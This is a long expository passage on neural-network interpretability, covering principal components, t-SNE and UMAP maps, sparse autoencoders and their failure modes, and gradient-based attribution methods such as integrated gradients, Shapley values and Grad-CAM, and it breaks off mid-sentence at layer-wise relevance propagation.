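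*CRAFT* includes a photograph of an astronaut on the moon that a ResNet50 classified as a shovel. Of the two most influential components, one was for dirt and the other looked like ski trousers, which people often wear when they clear snow. A heatmap alone would have shown that the legs and the ground mattered, but not what the network had detected there. The researchers chose the names "dirt" and "ski trousers" based on the crops with the highest strengths, and such names can fail at lower strengths, as they can for neurons.

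### Neurons against principal components

Components may be easier to handle than neurons without describing a layer more accurately. In *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025) compared the two in AlexNet, which won the ImageNet competition two years before GoogLeNet. For each layer, they recorded activations on many ImageNet photographs and computed the principal components. They ranked the components and the neurons by variance and compared the highest-ranked of each.

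In the first fully connected layer, the top 42 components accounted for 80% of the variance in the activations, whereas it took 2,782 neurons to account for the same share. In most layers, removing the highest-variance components reduced the network's accuracy more than removing the highest-variance neurons.

The third test involved 22 people. For each component or neuron, the researchers arranged pictures in a row from its lowest values to its highest, and made a second row of the same pictures in random order. Participants had to identify the ordered row, which is possible only if something visible changes steadily along it. On average, they did better with components than with neurons in every layer, and the difference was largest in the second convolutional layer and the first two fully connected layers.

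The variance figures favour PCA by design, because PCA chooses its components to capture as much variance as possible. They do show how strongly the neurons in that layer vary together, since the two figures would be about the same if the neurons were independent and equally variable. The removal test is more informative because PCA doesn't use the network's accuracy to choose components, but deleting a component also removes more activity than deleting a neuron. The user study avoids both problems. However, people can recognize an ordered row without being able to say what changes along it, and the order might partly reflect broad properties such as brightness.

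The paper's results and claim are limited to AlexNet. They don't show that principal components are the right units. Principal components must be orthogonal, but a layer in superposition has more features than dimensions, so its features can't all be orthogonal.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) look for the part of the residual stream that holds concepts a model is ready to put into words. For each layer, they measure how a small change in the stream affects the model's later outputs, averaged over 1,000 prompts, which gives one direction for every token in the vocabulary. These directions describe a region they call the J-space.

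The researchers define the J-space as every point that a few token directions can produce with non-negative strengths. Unlike PCA, this limits the number of directions in use at once, not the number of dimensions. There are more tokens than dimensions, so the directions may span the entire stream. For example, if a plane has three such directions and only one may be active at a time, the permitted points form three rays. No single axis contains all three rays, but one direction and one strength are enough to describe any point on them. The strengths are non-negative, as in NMF, but the directions are derived from their effect on the output rather than from the best fit to a table of activations.

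### Maps of many inputs

To draw a map, the researcher reduces each row of the table, which represents one input, to two coordinates. Some distortion is unavoidable. At most three points can all be the same distance apart on a flat sheet, but four can in three dimensions, as the corners of a regular tetrahedron are, and 529 can in 528 dimensions. Dey and colleagues point out that reducing a layer to two dimensions loses a great deal of information.

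The simplest map plots each activation vector by its strengths along the first two PCA components. This projection can shorten distances but never lengthen them, so two points are at least as far apart in the layer as they are on the map. Points that coincide on the map may still differ greatly along the components left out.

The method t-SNE, which van der Maaten and Hinton introduced in 2008, tries to keep each point's near neighbours instead. It turns the distance d between points i and j into a probability that i would pick j as its neighbour:

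p(j|i) ∝ exp(−d² / 2σᵢ²)

The program adjusts the width σᵢ separately for each point until the point has a chosen effective number of neighbours, called the perplexity, usually between 5 and 50. It then places the points on the map and moves them until a similar set of probabilities, computed from distances on the map, matches the first set as closely as possible. The measure of mismatch penalizes separating true neighbours more heavily than bringing distant points together.

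Because the widths adapt, a cluster's size on the map means very little. If a point has two neighbours at distances 1 and 2 and a width of 1, their probabilities are 0.82 and 0.18. In a cluster ten times as spread out, the distances are 10 and 20, the width becomes 10, and the probabilities are still 0.82 and 0.18. The two clusters will therefore appear about the same size on the map.

Distances between clusters are unreliable for a related reason. The exponential is about 10⁻²² for a point ten widths away and about 10⁻⁸⁷ for one twenty widths away. Both are effectively zero, so the calculation does little to place the more distant cluster further away on the map. On a t-SNE map of photographs, the dog cluster may lie next to the cats or on the far side of the trucks, depending on the starting positions.

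UMAP, a newer and usually faster method, has much the same limits. It links each point to a fixed number of nearest neighbours and weights each link by how much farther away that neighbour is than the nearest one. The nearest neighbour always gets a weight of 1, however far away it is, so an isolated point can look like a member of the closest group. UMAP then pulls linked points together on the map and pushes randomly chosen pairs apart. The minimum distance setting controls how tightly points can pack, so the compactness of a cluster depends partly on the value the user chose.

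In both methods, a very low number of neighbours can break an even cloud of random points into clumps, and a high number can merge small groups into large ones. A researcher who sees a promising cluster should redraw the map with other settings and starting positions, then measure the distances in the original activations. Maps remain useful for browsing, as in activation atlases, which fill such a map with generated images.

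### Smooth curves from random steps

PCA maps avoid the arbitrary settings, but they can also show structure that comes from the method. Researchers sometimes record a network's weights throughout training, apply PCA and plot the path. These paths tend to be smooth curves, with most of the variance in the first two components, which suggests that training follows a simple route.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what the same plot looks like for a path with no route at all. In a random walk, each position is the previous one plus a random step. They proved that for a long walk in a space with many more dimensions than steps, component k accounts for this share of the variance:

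6 / (π²k²)

The first component therefore explains 61% of the walk's variance and the second 15%, or 76% together, even though each step goes in a new random direction. At step t of n, the walk's coordinate on component k is proportional to cos(πkt/n). Plotting the first component against the second gives a parabola, and other pairs of components give looping Lissajous curves. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched the predicted curves very closely.

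The curve is smooth because each position is the sum of all the steps so far. The positions after 500 and 510 steps have their first 500 steps in common, so they lie close together, while the positions after 1 and 1,000 steps have only one in common. PCA picks out this gradual movement away from earlier positions. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found that the variances for two real cases, a linear model and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, resembled those of a random walk with a steady drift added. Training does reduce the error, so its steps aren't entirely random, but the smooth curve isn't evidence of that.

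The proof concerns weights during training. It doesn't apply to a table of activations for unrelated photographs, whose order is arbitrary, but it is more relevant to activations that build up in sequence. Like weights during training, a language model's residual stream is a running total, so a PCA plot of one token's stream across layers could show a smooth arc even if the layers' contributions were unrelated. Comparing the plot with simulated random walks of the same length and number of dimensions would show how much of the arc needs another explanation.

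## Sparse autoencoders and larger sets of components

If a layer is in superposition, a few components can reproduce its activations exactly and still misreport what they contain. Suppose a residual stream has two dimensions and stores three features, in directions 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Only one feature is active at a time. When the second has strength 2, the activation vector is (−1, 1.73). PCA can use the two axes as its components and rebuild every vector perfectly, but it then describes this input with the strengths −1 and 1.73, neither of which represents a feature. NMF has a similar problem in layers without negative activations, where it can use one component per neuron to rebuild any table of activations without identifying any features.

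Matching the features requires three components, one more than the stream has dimensions. But the three directions add up to zero, so the strengths (0, 2, 0) and (1, 3, 1) produce the same vector, as do infinitely many others. The solution is to assume that few features are active at once and to prefer the description with the fewest active components. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) build this preference into their training.

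### One activation vector through a sparse autoencoder

An SAE has two layers. The encoder computes a strength fᵢ for each component from the activation vector x, and the decoder adds up the components' directions in those strengths:

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b

Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss small on average:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (f₁ + f₂ + …)

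The first term penalizes reconstruction error. The second, called an L1 penalty, favours few and small strengths, and λ sets how much it counts. For the example above, let the encoder weights equal the three directions, with every bias bᵢ at −0.2, the decoder bias b at zero and λ at 0.4:

1. The products of x = (−1, 1.73) with the three directions are −1, 2 and −1.
2. After the bias and the ReLU, the strengths are 0, 1.8 and 0.
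3. The decoder returns 1.8 · d₂ = (−0.9, 1.56).
4. The squared error is 0.04 and the penalty is 0.72, so the loss is 0.76.

The SAE has found the right feature but underestimates its strength because of the penalty. The exact strength of 2 would give a higher loss of 0.80. The strengths (1, 3, 1) would also rebuild x exactly, but with a loss of 2.

If features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 2, the vector is (1, 1.73). The encoder gives 0.8, 0.8 and 0 for the three features, and the reconstruction, (0.4, 0.69), is less than half as long as the original vector. Real layers have far more dimensions, so they can hold several active features with less interference, but the method still depends on most features being inactive.

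A TopK SAE keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero, instead of using a penalty. With k = 1 and no bias, it would rebuild the first vector exactly. However, it has to use the same k for simple and complicated inputs. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so some inputs can have more active components than others. JumpReLU replaces the limit with a learned threshold for each component.

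The encoder is deliberately simple. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, point out that finding the sparsest exact description is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. The language model can't be solving that problem at every token, so a stronger algorithm might find features that the model can't extract from its activations. An SAE encoder is about as powerful as one of the model's MLP layers, and it needs little enough compute to train on billions of activation vectors.

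### Whether this counts as dimensionality reduction

Apart from the added bias, an SAE is a factorization like PCA and NMF, but it usually has more components than the layer has neurons. Bricken's group say that the decomposition is not new. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it as classical sparse coding, a technique for images and sound, applied to the inside of a network. CRAFT must solve for the component strengths for each new image, but an SAE computes them in a single step.

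Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) expand the description of a layer as a whole, but they usually shorten the description of a single input. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 components on a layer of 512 neurons. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million components on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, and in each case fewer than 300 were active on an average token. A person can therefore read the few hundred components that describe one token, but nobody can read the full list, so researchers depend on automatic descriptions.

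### What the components respond to

Papers usually call the components "features" or "latents". They may not match the features a network uses, but the first results were encouraging. Bricken's group studied a one-layer transformer and focused on 4,096 components. One of them responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activate the component. When the group fixed its strength at a high value, the model continued a list of numbers with Arabic text. No single neuron responds to Arabic script in the same way. The neuron whose activations follow the component's most closely responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

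The Arabic component was one of several hand-picked examples. For a fairer sample, one of the researchers rated 162 components and neurons without knowing which was which, using passages from the whole range of activations, not only the top. The median score was 0 for neurons, meaning he couldn't form a hypothesis, and 12 for components, where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable. Claude also used descriptions of components to pick out the tokens each one makes more likely, and was right 74% of the time, compared with 58% for neurons and 50% for guessing. This test is important because the SAE had no information about effects on the output during training, so any agreement between a component's effects and what activates it must come from the model.

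Templeton and colleagues showed about eight months later that the method worked on a commercial model. They found components for the Golden Gate Bridge, errors in code and sarcasm. Many responded to the same concept in several languages, and some responded to pictures of it, although the SAE was trained only on activations from text. Changing a component's strength changed the model's answers in the expected way. The group also found components related to deception and power-seeking, but warned against drawing strong conclusions from them, since a model can represent the idea of lying without lying.

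*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) covers every layer of three vision transformers. Its team labelled about 6,600 components by hand. In blind ratings, both the team and 16 people from outside the field found components clearer than neurons in all layers. Some components resemble GoogLeNet's units, such as a family of curve detectors that together cover every angle. Others arise because a vision transformer cuts an image into patches. For example, one corner detector in the first layer responds only if the corner lies within a single patch.

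The same team also tested whether a small selection of units could account for the class score. They kept the units that seemed most important for an image, replaced the rest with their typical values, and measured how much of the score remained. Averaged over selections of different sizes, components preserved 94% of the score in the standard vision transformer and neurons 61%. In CLIP the figures were 82% and 32%. These results don't contradict Arora and colleagues' finding that neurons do just as well, because that finding concerned language models.

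### What the components miss

The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. In the largest SAE, about 65% of the 34 million components never activated on a sample of 10 million tokens, so roughly 12 million were in use. In the smallest, only 2% never activated.

Unexplained variance doesn't show how much the missing part matters to the model. Bricken and colleagues therefore replaced the activations of their one-layer model with the SAE's reconstruction and measured how much worse its predictions became. This raised the loss by 21% as much as setting the whole layer to zero did. With their largest SAE, which has 131,072 components, the figure fell to 5.5%. They advise caution with such percentages because they expect many rare features that each account for very little.

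Good reconstruction also doesn't guarantee the right components. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations with 100 dimensions from 3,200 known feature directions, about 20 of which were active at a time. They trained four types of SAE, each with the correct number of components and the correct sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, all four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. But three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all among the most common, and the fourth, a TopK SAE, recovered 43%.

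When all features were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 directions. So the problem isn't impossible, at least in this artificial form. Random directions are also a simplification, since Bricken's group found that the components of real models form clusters of similar directions.

### Components that split or absorb one another

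The number of components affects what each one means. In an SAE with 512 components, Bricken and colleagues found one for base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits. They found three in an SAE with 4,096 components and many more in one with 16,384. One of their larger SAEs had over a hundred components that responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. They call this feature splitting. They think it makes the exact number of components less important, because a small SAE summarizes what a larger one shows in detail.

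Absorption is more troublesome because it makes a component fail without warning. Suppose an SAE has a component for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". Both should be active on "lion", but the sparsity penalty discourages this. If the two directions are at right angles and each has strength 1, the strengths add up to 2, while a single component that points halfway between them rebuilds the same vector with a strength of 1.41. The SAE can therefore lower its loss by including "starts with L" in the "lion" component and leaving the general component off. The general component then activates on "letter" and "lamp" but not on "lion".

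Features that always occur together are even harder to separate, and *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that no method that relies only on reconstruction can do so reliably without further assumptions. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, wrote in 2025 that Matryoshka SAEs, which make a small change to the loss, seem to reduce absorption substantially. But a Matryoshka SAE was one of the three types that recovered few of the artificial features.

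### Different components from different seeds

Some researchers hoped that SAEs would eventually list every feature in a model, so that someone could check, for example, that the model will never lie. This assumes there is one correct list. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changing only the random starting weights. They matched each component in one SAE with its best counterpart in another, and counted the pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 both between their encoder directions and between their decoder directions.

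In a small language model, Pythia 160M, two SAEs with 32,768 components each shared 42% of them. In Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 components each shared 30%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of an average SAE's components appeared in only one run. Agreement was lower for larger SAEs and higher with longer training. SAEs with an L1 penalty were more consistent than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies of small L1 SAEs had found more than 90% agreement.

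The components that appeared only once had lower description scores on average, but some were very clear, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Any single run therefore misses components that people would find meaningful. The runs may differ partly because their SAEs divide the same region of activation space differently. Paulo and Belrose similarly treat an SAE as a useful way of dividing the space rather than a list of the features the model "truly" uses.

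Bricken and colleagues found contrary evidence. When they trained a second transformer from different starting weights, its SAE had an Arabic component whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the first transformer's Arabic component. The two results are compatible because Arabic script is an unusually distinct category, which is partly why Bricken and colleagues chose it.

### Readable components without training

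Components can score well on automated tests of readability even in an untrained network, so a good score alone does not show that they reflect what a network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models whose weights had been replaced with random numbers of the same average and spread. In many settings, automatic descriptions of 100 components from each SAE scored about the same for these models as for trained ones. Scores were close to chance in a control that gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared.

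The control suggests why random networks do so well. An ordinary network always gives the token "span" the same embedding, and random layers change the embedding without erasing it. A component that responds only to "span" is therefore easy to describe, even though the network has learned nothing about the word. Heap and colleagues found that components in random models tended to respond to one or a few tokens, while those in trained models responded to more varied tokens in later layers. They conclude that a high average description score is not enough to show that an SAE has succeeded, but not that SAEs fail on trained models. Bricken's group had reached a compatible result in 2023 using shuffled weights, when they found many single-token components and could make little sense of the rest.

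Korznikov and colleagues made a similar comparison but randomized the SAE instead of the language model. In one version they fixed the decoder's directions at random values, in another they fixed the encoder, and in a third they let each decoder direction move only slightly from its random start (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8). The main results, for a layer of Gemma 2 2B, were:

| Measure | Fully trained SAE | Partly random SAE |
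|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of automatic descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts with a few components | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The third version is less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that starting point that training favours, which is very high in a space of 2,304 dimensions. The encoder was also free to learn. The comparison still counts against the measures, because their scores barely changed under a restriction that should have made the right directions much harder to find.

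### Comparisons with simple probes and steering

Some researchers have asked whether the components help with a task, leaving aside whether they are the true ones. One common task is probing, or training a simple classifier to detect a concept from a model's activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compares classifiers that use 16 or 128 SAE components with five standard methods that use the activations directly. The comparison uses a collection of 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as detecting whether a headline appeared on a front page.

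They also tried to imitate a researcher who has to choose a method without seeing the test results. For each task, they picked the method that did best on separate validation data and measured its score on the test data. Adding the SAE classifiers to the options changed the choice in 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. SAEs also gave no average improvement with few training examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels, the conditions in which the group had expected readable components to help most. When the test texts differed from the training texts, for instance in language, SAE classifiers often did worse than plain logistic regression. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a blog post about the project, describes how promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once the researchers found a strong enough alternative.

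Smith's team at Google DeepMind studied a task closer to AI safety, detecting whether a user wants help with something harmful. They trained classifiers on requests that included some known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions) and tested them on other jailbreaks. Classifiers trained on the plain activations were nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A classifier using a single SAE component couldn't fit even the training data. Classifiers using about 20 components could, but they did clearly worse on the new jailbreaks, and further SAE training on chat data closed only about half the gap. A classifier trained on the SAE's reconstruction also did worse, so the SAE had apparently lost some of the relevant information. The team gave SAE research a lower priority but kept SAEs as one of its tools.

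Ordinary classifiers have one advantage in these tests, because they learn from labelled examples of the concept, while an SAE learns its components before the task is chosen. Smith and colleagues also suggest that the model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the SAE's lack of one would be accurate. But a classifier is still the better choice for someone who needs a detector and has labelled examples.

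In steering, researchers change a model's activations to push its answers towards a concept. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering, states in its subtitle that "even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders". Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, reply that the benchmark understated how well SAEs can steer. When they used labelled data to select and name the components, SAEs came close to LoRA, a common method of fine-tuning a model with a small number of extra weights. This suggests that choosing the wrong components, or describing them wrongly, accounts for much of the poor result. However, using labelled data gives up part of the original appeal of SAEs, which was that they needed no labels.

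### Discovering concepts nobody has named

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites two other responses, one that tries to repair the method and one that narrows the claims for it. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) address the instability with archetypal SAEs for large vision models, which require each component's direction to be a weighted average of real activation vectors. This limits how much the directions can differ between runs. Consistency is necessary for a reliable list of components but not sufficient, since PCA is consistent and can still describe an input by two numbers, neither of which corresponds to a feature.

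Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) state their argument in their paper's title, *Use sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known concepts*. The tests of probing and steering all start from a concept that somebody has already named. When nobody knows what to look for, there are no labels for training a supervised classifier.

Using SAE components, the Google DeepMind team found that the harmful and harmless requests in its training data differed in formatting, for instance in whether they ended with a bracket. The team corrected this before comparing the methods. The vision transformer study also used components to find and remove misleading cues in image classifiers. But Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could expose similar faults in their datasets. There are fewer careful comparisons between SAEs and simpler methods for finding such faults than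 for probing.

An SAE can also be useful for discovery without providing a complete inventory of a model's concepts. A researcher who notices a component for final brackets can count the brackets in the data, and the finding stands even if another random seed would not have produced that component. But if an SAE has no component for deception, it doesn't follow that the model lacks the concept. The concept may be in the part of the activations that the SAE failed to reconstruct, or another run might have found it.

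## Attributing an output to parts of the input

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that the Labrador logit for the puppy photograph doesn't by itself determine how much each part of the photograph contributed to it. The photograph has 150,528 values but only one Labrador logit, so infinitely many sets of contributions add up to that logit. Each attribution method therefore needs its own definition of a contribution.

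### Removing a part

The most direct approach is to remove a part and measure how much the output falls. If f(x) is the output for the input x, and x∖i is the same input without part i, the contribution of part i is

aᵢ = f(x) − f(x∖i)

Researchers call this leave-one-out or, for images, occlusion. Zeiler and Fergus introduced the image version in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), where they moved a grey square across a photograph and recorded the classifier's output at each position. The changes in output form a saliency map, a heatmap of attribution over the image. *Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space* (2023) uses the relative drop in output. If the Labrador probability falls from 0.8 to 0.2 when the square covers an ear, the covered pixels get 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75. A pixel's total is the sum over all squares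 that covered it.

Each position of the square that covers part of the input requires another run of the network. A square 32 pixels wide that moves 16 pixels at a time takes 169 runs on a GoogLeNet input, while covering every pixel separately would take 50,176.

Occlusion shows what the network would output if part of the input were missing. The network needs a complete input, so the missing part has to be replaced with something. A grey square adds a visible object to the image, and *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) mentions a variant that uses random pixels instead. An occlusion map can also show which class the network scores highest when each region is covered. In *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2017), such a map showed that a network confused an Afghan hound with an ice lolly.

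Occlusion also misses parts of the input that can substitute for each other. Suppose the output is the larger of x₁ and x₂, which represent the puppy's two ears, and both are 1. Covering either ear leaves the output at 1, so both ears get a contribution of 0.

### Gradients and gradient times input

Computing gradients takes only one backward pass. Wang and colleagues describe the earliest gradient maps, in which Simonyan and colleagues scored each pixel by the largest absolute gradient among its three colour values. These maps show where a tiny change to the input would affect the output most.

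Multiplying each gradient by the input value turns this sensitivity into an estimate of the contribution:

aᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

For a weighted sum such as f = 3x₁ + 2x₂, this method gives 3x₁ and 2x₂, exactly the amount by which the output would fall if that input were set to zero. For a neural network it is only an approximation. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* applies the same rule to hidden layers, with activations in place of pixels. Olah and colleagues chose it for its simplicity, but GoogLeNet's max pooling, which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring activations, produced checkerboard noise in the gradients. They therefore divided the gradient among the neighbours in proportion to their activations, instead of passing all of it to the largest.

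Gradients can miss a contribution completely when the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

This function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the output is 1 and the gradient is 0, so gradient times input is also 0, even though x is the only input and the output would be 0 if x were 0. The same can happen in a classifier that already has more than enough evidence for a class.

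### Adding up gradients from a baseline

Integrated gradients, the method Sundararajan and colleagues propose, avoids this problem by also using gradients from before the output levelled off. It starts from a baseline x′, a reference input that represents the absence of anything to detect, and changes it gradually into the real input x:

aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The integral is the average gradient along the straight line from x′ to x. In the example, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half, so the average is 0.5. The attribution is (2 − 0) · 0.5 = 1, which is the full change in the output.

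In practice, a program computes the gradient at evenly spaced points on the line and averages the results. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the sum of the attributions within 5% of the correct value, though a translation network needed up to 1,000. For GoogLeNet, they used a black image as the baseline, so the points on the line were copies of the photograph at increasing brightness.

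They also applied the method to a network that grades eye disease from photographs of the retina. The attributions concentrated on a few spots that appeared to be lesions, with negative values inside the spots and positive values around their edges. In a network that sorts questions by type of answer, they found that the word "charles" counted as evidence for a yes-or-no question, presumably an accident of the training data.

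The result depends on the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has no content and gives an output near zero. When its output is near zero, the attributions account for nearly all of the model's output for the input being explained. The baseline also needs to be free of content because small changes to a picture of a microscope can bring its elephant score to zero, and if that picture were the baseline, the attributions would partly reflect those changes. For text they use embeddings of zero, which correspond to no real words but work because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings.

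With a black baseline, any black pixel gets zero attribution because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero. Completely black fur on a Labrador would therefore get no attribution, however much it affected the classification.

### When the order of changes matters

The function f = x₁ · x₂ shows how differently these methods can divide the same output. When the input changes from a baseline of (0, 0) to (1, 1), the output rises from 0 to 1, but changing only one input leaves it at 0.

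| Method | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one part | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Gradient times input | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Changing x₁, then x₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Changing x₂, then x₁ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley values | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

The function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ has an output of 1 at the input (1, 1). The gradient with respect to each variable equals the other variable, so both gradients are 1 there. Gradient times input therefore gives each variable a contribution of 1, and the contributions add up to 2, twice the output. Integrated gradients instead averages each gradient along the straight line from a baseline, here (0, 0), to the input. Both gradients equal α at the point (α, α) on this line, so each averages 1/2 as α goes from 0 to 1. Each variable then gets a contribution of 1/2, and the contributions add up to the output.

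Suppose the output is x₁x₂ and both inputs go from 0 to 1. If x₁ changes first, the output stays at 0 because x₂ is still 0. Changing x₂ then raises the output to 1, so x₂ gets all the credit. In the opposite order, x₁ gets it all. This is called path dependence, because the credit depends on the route from the baseline to the input even when both endpoints are fixed. Along a curved route where x₂ is always the square of x₁, adding up the gradients gives x₁ a third of the credit and x₂ two thirds. Every route gives the same result for a function that only adds its inputs, so path dependence comes from interactions between inputs.

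Shapley values deal with the order by averaging over all possible orders:

aᵢ = (1/n!) · Σ [f(S and i) − f(S)], added up over all orders of the n parts

Here S is the set of parts that come before i in a given order, and f(S) is the output when those parts have their real values and the rest have their baseline values. A part's Shapley value is therefore the average amount it adds to the output when the parts are introduced in random order. The idea comes from economics, where it is used to divide a project's cost among its participants.

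The drawback is the amount of computation. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that an image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 parts, which can be ordered in 10,000 factorial ways, and even a single order takes 10,000 runs of the network. Programs can sample a few orders, but they still have to run the network on images that are part photograph and part baseline, which may be unlike anything in the training data.

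### Axioms for attribution

Researchers have tried to narrow the choice by listing properties, or axioms, that any good attribution should have:

- **Completeness:** the attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the output for the input and for the baseline.
- **Sensitivity:** if the input and the baseline differ in only one part and their outputs differ, that part gets a non-zero attribution. A part that the function ignores gets zero.
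- **Linearity:** if a function is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.

Gradient times input fails completeness on x₁ · x₂, where its attributions add up to 2 rather than 1. It also fails sensitivity on the function that levels off. Removing one part at a time fails completeness too. Integrated gradients and Shapley values satisfy all three axioms. By linearity, for example, their attributions for x₁ · x₂ + 3x₁ at (1, 1) are 3.5 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂.

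Completeness lets us treat attributions as shares of the output. For a molecule that a chemistry network classified as active, Sundararajan and colleagues calculated that pairs of bonded atoms contributed 46% of the score and all other pairs −3%.

The axioms don't settle which method is right. For the function min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value along the straight line from baseline to input. Shapley values give each input 1/2, because the output rises only when the second input is switched from its baseline value, and each input comes second in one of the two possible orders. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective". They show that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal credit to interchangeable inputs with equal values, but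 Shapley values also have this property, since they average over many paths. Wang and colleagues add that an attribution can satisfy such axioms and still not be a useful explanation.

### Maps from a late layer

Gradient maps of individual pixels are detailed but noisy. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, work with the last convolutional layer instead, where channels respond to things like parts of objects but their activations still have positions. For a class with logit y and channels A₁, A₂ and so on, the method has two steps:

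αₖ = the average of ∂y/∂Aₖ[x,y] over all positions

map[x,y] = ReLU(α₁A₁[x,y] + α₂A₂[x,y] + …)

Suppose the Labrador logit gives a floppy-ear channel a weight of 0.5 and a whisker channel a weight of −0.4. At the puppy's head, the two channels have activations of 4 and 0, so the map's value there is 2. At the kitten's face, the activations are 0 and 5, which gives −2, and the ReLU turns this into 0. The map therefore shows only the parts of the image that support the class. Selvaraju and colleagues found that without the ReLU, the maps sometimes highlighted other objects as well.

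Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass. For VGG-16, its map is 14 by 14, so each value covers 16 by 16 pixels of the photograph. Grad-CAM gives each channel the same weight at every position, which hides cases where a detector supports the class in one place and counts against it in another. An earlier method, CAM, produces the same kind of map but works only on networks that average the last layer's channels over all positions just before the output.

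On a photograph of a boxer dog and a tiger cat, Grad-CAM's map for each class highlighted only the matching animal. Occlusion gave similar maps but needed far more computation. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at every ReLU, gave sharper maps, but they were nearly identical for the two classes. Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied the two kinds of map together and obtained a detailed picture of the cat that included its stripes. Although stripes matter for recognising a tiger cat, this combined map is weak evidence that the network used them, because its fine detail comes from guided backpropagation, which hardly depends on the class.

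### A saliency map of the Labrador

For the photograph of the puppy and the kitten, a good saliency map for "Labrador retriever" should be bright over the puppy and dark over the kitten. If it is bright over the floor instead, the network may be relying on the background. However, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* raises two objections to such maps.

One objection is that pixels are poor units of meaning. A pixel's meaning depends on its neighbours, and its value changes with the photograph's brightness and contrast even when the dog stays the same. If the map is bright over the ear, the network might have used the ear's shape, colour or fur texture. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes explanations that locate a region from those that break a prediction down into concepts. Olah and colleagues instead attribute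 the output to hidden layers, so that the result can refer to a floppy-ear detector.

The other objection is that a map covers only one class at a time. Suppose a patch of ear contributes 0.3 to the Labrador logit and 0.4 to the beagle logit. The patch is bright on the Labrador map, even though it favours "beagle" over "Labrador". A researcher who already suspects a beagle can attribute the Labrador logit minus the beagle logit, which by linearity gives the patch −0.1. But with 1,000 classes, someone who doesn't know which comparison matters would need many maps.

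### Passing the output back layer by layer

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output and divides it among the neurons of the layer before, then divides each neuron's share among its own inputs, and so on back to the pixels or tokens. The shares are called relevances. In every layer they should add up to the output, apart from small losses. For a layer that computes weighted sums, a common rule is

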